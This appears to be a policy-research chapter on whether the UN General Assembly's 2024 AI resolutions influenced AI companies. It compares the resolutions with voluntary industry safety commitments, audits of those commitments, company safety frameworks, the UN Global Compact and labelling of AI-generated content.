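Agencies' budgets would show whether anyone paid for extra advisers because of the General Assembly. The early signs are poor. In July 2025, a year after the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, the Secretary-General was still presenting it with possible ways to raise the money (United Nations, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, 2025).

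Successive drafts with the agencies' comments attached would show whether the advice changed anything. Finally, researchers could compare countries that asked for help at about the same time but received it in different years, using those still waiting as the missing comparison group. This would measure the effect of UN advisers. Only the request lists and budgets could then connect the advisers to the resolutions.

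Researchers could test the influence of diplomatic networks in a similar way. Besides the group that China and Zambia lead, the ITU lists a Group of Friends on AI for sustainable development that the United States and Morocco set up in June 2024. If members of either group wrote strategies sooner than similar countries outside it, or wrote different ones, the difference would be worth investigating. Governments choose whether to join, though, so a selection effect is possible here too.

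Researchers can still collect this evidence. Thirty countries were writing their first AI strategies at the end of 2025. Cambodia had a draft for 2025 to 2030 with six priorities, including skills, data and ethical AI, according to the OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026). These governments' drafts and correspondence with UN advisers will be much harder to find in ten years.

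## AI companies and the resolutions

Companies would do most of the testing, labelling and incident reporting that the UN General Assembly encourages in resolution 78/265, yet the Assembly asks very little of them directly. It invites them to help develop rules, and extends the safeguards in paragraph 6 from states to "other stakeholders" only "where applicable". Only paragraph 9 opens with companies, and there the Assembly encourages them to obey the law, which they must already do, and to act in line with the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

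The UN General Assembly asks for even less in the China-led resolution, 78/311. In paragraph 8 it encourages governments, companies, campaign groups, universities and others to cooperate more on capacity-building and remove barriers that keep people from benefiting from AI. A company would meet this request by running a free AI course for teachers in Lusaka.

### What companies said

On the day the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote on X that the company fully supported the text and called the consensus "a critical step towards establishing international guardrails", according to SiliconANGLE's *United Nations gives green light to first resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). Smith did not announce any changes at Microsoft. Other leading developers seem to have said little or nothing about the resolution.

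Companies seem to have said even less about the Chinese resolution in July. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN sought a reaction from Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a member of the UN's AI advisory body (Zhao, 2024, *UN adopts China-proposed AI resolution, expert calls it key global attempt*).

*Microsoft at the 79th session of United Nations General Assembly*, a September 2024 post by Microsoft's vice president for UN affairs, Chris Sharrock, mentions both resolutions in a single sentence of background. Sharrock writes that Microsoft had argued throughout for safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The post also lists billions of dollars in grants and discounted software, and training for millions of people. These fit the aims of 78/311, but much of the work was under way before July 2024. Microsoft says it was the only company to give its views at every consultation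 on the Global Digital Compact. Sharrock does not credit either resolution with changing Microsoft's practices, though a company that follows the UN so closely would be among the most likely to do so.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic search of the companies' safety frameworks, usage policies and model documentation for references to the two resolutions, so there may be citations that no one has noticed. A passing citation would prove little, though, and the reasons a company gives for changing a policy are better evidence. OpenAI (2026) attributed the new governance framework it published in May to emerging legal requirements, naming a Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The foreword and summary of main points in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) attribute recent changes to more capable systems, wider use and rising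 expectations, and mention neither resolution.

### From the companies to the UN

There is better evidence that AI companies influenced the resolutions than the reverse. Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024) describes resolution 78/265 as based on the voluntary commitments that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others made to the White House in July 2023. That description is fair for many of the safety items but not for the whole text, since the companies had promised little about aid to poor countries.

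In July 2023 the companies promised to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Item 6(d) of the resolution is about public understanding of AI systems' "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate civil use". The phrase is unusual enough to suggest a common source, although it probably reached the Assembly through the G7's code of conduct, which also contains it. So when one of these companies tests a model before release or describes its limits, it is doing something the Assembly encourages, but which it had promised to do eight months before the resolution.

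### Promises that companies signed

Companies cannot sign a UN resolution, but they have signed other voluntary texts on the same subjects. These texts are useful for comparison because each has a list of signatories and contains promises that outsiders can check.

| Text | Companies that signed | Main promises | What auditors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, from July 2023 | 16, in three rounds | Test models, guard them against theft, label AI-made audio and images, report publicly | Public evidence for 53% of the promises on average |
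| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | None | None | Nothing to audit |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20 | Publish a safety framework, with limits on acceptable risk | 12 published one; median score 18% against a demanding standard |
| Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | 17 | Test models, keep safety teams, protect data | No published audit, apparently |

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, audited the oldest of these. They split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

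OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13 percent. The companies did worst at showing that they protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. They averaged 17 percent on this measure, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the American AI Safety Institute.

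These scores probably understate what the companies did, because the companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments and firms have good reasons to keep quiet about their security. The scores may also overstate the effect of the commitments. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better, which would be a selection effect. Because outsiders cannot tell what companies changed as a result of signing, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose it.

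### The Seoul frameworks

In May 2024, two months after the Assembly adopted 78/265, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Companies that signed promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They agreed to define the level of risk they would not accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

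According to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, 12 of the 20 signatories published a framework and six did not. Of the other two, IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI on its devices. The version of the list online in December 2025 still showed 12.

Resolution 78/265 is unlikely to have caused companies to publish their safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs before it, in September and December 2023. Google DeepMind's came out in May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement, and most of the others appeared in February 2025, within days of the Seoul deadline. That clustering is good evidence that the Seoul promise affected when companies published, and probably whether some of them published at all. The General Assembly set no deadline for companies, so no similar clustering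 could follow its vote.

The contents of the frameworks were less impressive. The Midas Project, an American watchdog, found that most of the sixteen original signatories had not kept every part of the promise, according to *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). The fullest audit is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then weighted the results by importance.

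Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Cohere scored lowest, at 8, and the median was 18. A company that combined the best provision any company had written for each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the exacting standard only partly explains the low scores. More than half of the companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for the biggest decisions, including whether to pause development.

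The companies behaved roughly as Linos and Pegram would expect of an organisation given a text with both firm and vague parts. The Seoul promise to publish a framework by a set date was easy to check, and a majority of companies kept it. The companies could largely decide how strict their frameworks should be, and they mostly wrote ones that left them discretion.

The 18 percent should not be compared with the 53 percent for the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had publicly done what they promised, while Stelling and colleagues compared companies' written promises with what a nuclear operator might have to write. A company can score well on the second measure and still ignore its framework. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the evaluation results its framework promised. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42, a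 company from the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third in their scoring.

### Chinese developers

Three of the six companies that signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework are Chinese: Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign. But in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments that a state-backed industry alliance had drawn up. METR points readers to a Carnegie Endowment article arguing that these commitments mirror the Seoul ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review that Yoshua Bengio chairs, lists them in its references beside Western companies' frameworks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, went further in July 2025 and published a framework with risk thresholds.

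China's own resolution, 78/311, cannot have been the model for the companies' promises to test their systems, because it contains nothing on testing. The American-led resolution could have been, since China co-sponsored it, but the Seoul commitments are closer in form and were only seven months old when the companies made their promises. Without an audit, nobody outside these companies can say how far they have kept those promises.

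### Rewriting the promises

Companies have often revised their frameworks, and some of the most important changes dropped a commitment. In April 2025 OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three kinds of dangerous capability and no longer includes persuasion, a category in the first version. According to the headline of Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. The new version also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

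Anthropic made a deeper change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause the development and deployment of a model if it could not put adequate protections in place before the model reached the next level of danger. The pledge was part of its original policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a British research centre. An Anthropic executive said that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for a safety roadmap, published risk reports with external review, and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) presented the new policy as more transparent and accountable. It had revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its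 list of versions.

The executive's reason is the problem Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described in deep agreements without penalties. Resolution 78/265 did not help, since it contains no request to pause anything because of dangerous capabilities. Even if it had contained one, the company would have lost nothing by ignoring it.

GovAI notes that company frameworks became a foundation for California's law on frontier AI, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation if they break it, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. The fine is small for companies of this size, but the voluntary commitments carried no penalty.

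The wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) follows EU and California rules rather than the General Assembly's text. The framework sorts risks into the four categories that the EU's code of practice specifies: cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its own list thirteen months earlier, so its return in a document written for regulators reflects the EU code. The framework also has a section on responding to a "critical safety incident", which is the term in California's statute. The Assembly's phrase in item 6(c) is "artificial intelligence incidents".

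OpenAI still uses the *Preparedness Framework* to manage its most serious risks, so the new text may have changed the company's reporting more than its practices.

### The Global Compact

The UN has tried for much longer to influence companies in general. In 2000 Secretary-General Kofi Annan launched the Global Compact. Companies that join pledge to respect principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption, and must report on their progress every year. The UN can expel a company that doesn't report, but nobody checks whether the reports are true.

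Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash tested the Compact's effect in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2015), using ratings of about 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. Members did worse than non-members on the costly and fundamental measures of human rights and environmental performance, and improved only on superficial ones. Berliner and Prakash concluded that the lack of monitoring let companies enjoy the goodwill of membership without making expensive changes.

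Companies with a poor record may have been keener to join, which would make the Compact look worse than it is. Later research is also more mixed. In a 2020 article in *Management Science*, Jun Li and Di Wu counted news reports of environmental and social misconduct before and after companies joined. Privately owned companies had fewer incidents afterwards, but companies listed on a stock exchange did not. Li and Wu attribute the difference to shareholder pressure. Other researchers have found that companies carry out more of the principles the longer they belong, though this may be partly because uncommitted companies leave.

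An AI company has less reason to act on the General Assembly's resolutions than a member of the UN Global Compact has to act on the Compact. Companies do not sign the resolutions or report on them, and they cannot be expelled for ignoring them. If listed companies mostly did not change after signing a UN pledge themselves, a resolution adopted by governments is unlikely to have more effect.

### The Guiding Principles and the law

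The Guiding Principles, which the Assembly recommends to companies in paragraph 9 of 78/265, have a better record. The UN's Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in June 2011, but they are not binding. They start from the state's duty to protect people from abuses by business. They also ask companies to carry out "due diligence", which means looking for harm to human rights in their operations and supply chains, dealing with it and accounting for what they did.

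In Germany, for example, the government adopted a national plan based on the Principles in 2016. The plan left due diligence voluntary but set a target that at least half of companies with more than 500 employees should be doing it by 2020. The government's survey that year found that between 13 and 17 percent were. In June 2021 parliament passed a law that made due diligence compulsory for the largest companies from 2023. France had passed its own law in 2017, and the EU adopted a directive in 2024, which it has since narrowed.

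The Principles were not the only cause. Campaigners in both countries also pressed for a law after the 2013 collapse of Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed garment factories, killed more than 1,100 people. But the German records link the UN text to a plan, the plan to a target, and the missed target to a statute. That is far stronger evidence of influence than anything yet visible for the AI resolutions. The German process also depended on the government measuring what companies did, and nobody has set a target or run a survey for either AI text.

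AI companies cite the Guiding Principles. Meta's 2021 human rights policy, for example, commits the company to respecting human rights as set out in the Principles. The UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a report by experts, examines how the Principles apply to buying and using AI systems. Governments are large customers, so a ministry could require due diligence in a contract without waiting for a new law. If that happens, it will be hard to credit resolution 78/265, because the Council's working group on business has existed since 2011 and the Assembly only pointed companies to a standard that others had developed.

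### Can anyone trace watermarking to the Assembly?

A resolution could still change what companies do if a government requires what the Assembly encouraged. Labels on AI-generated content are the best place to look for this effect, because they are visible and several countries now require them.

Some AI companies were working on labelling before the Assembly encouraged "watermarking or labelling" in March 2024, which weakens the case that the resolution prompted them. Adobe, Microsoft and other companies founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021 to develop a standard for recording a file's origin in its metadata. Google released SynthID, a watermark for AI-generated images, in August 2023, and OpenAI began attaching C2PA metadata to its images in February 2024. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, the eight companies that made audio or visual models averaged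 84 percent on the White House commitment to label content, higher than the average for any other commitment. Six of the eight sat on the C2PA steering committee.

This fits the idea that a common labelling standard doesn't need penalties to enforce it. But the standard came from an industry body, and the companies had commercial reasons to want it. In its 2026 report, Microsoft attributes its work on watermarks and C2PA metadata to the growth of deepfakes and fraud.

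National rules have probably extended labelling since then, but the Chinese and European rules originated before the resolution. Kazakhstan and Vietnam are more promising cases because they legislated later. To show that the resolution changed a company's conduct there, a researcher would need drafting papers in which officials took the labelling clause from item 6(g), and a developer that began labelling content for users in that country because of that clause. A local company that labelled nothing before the law would be a better test than a large international developer, which had probably already built its labelling tools for China and the EU.
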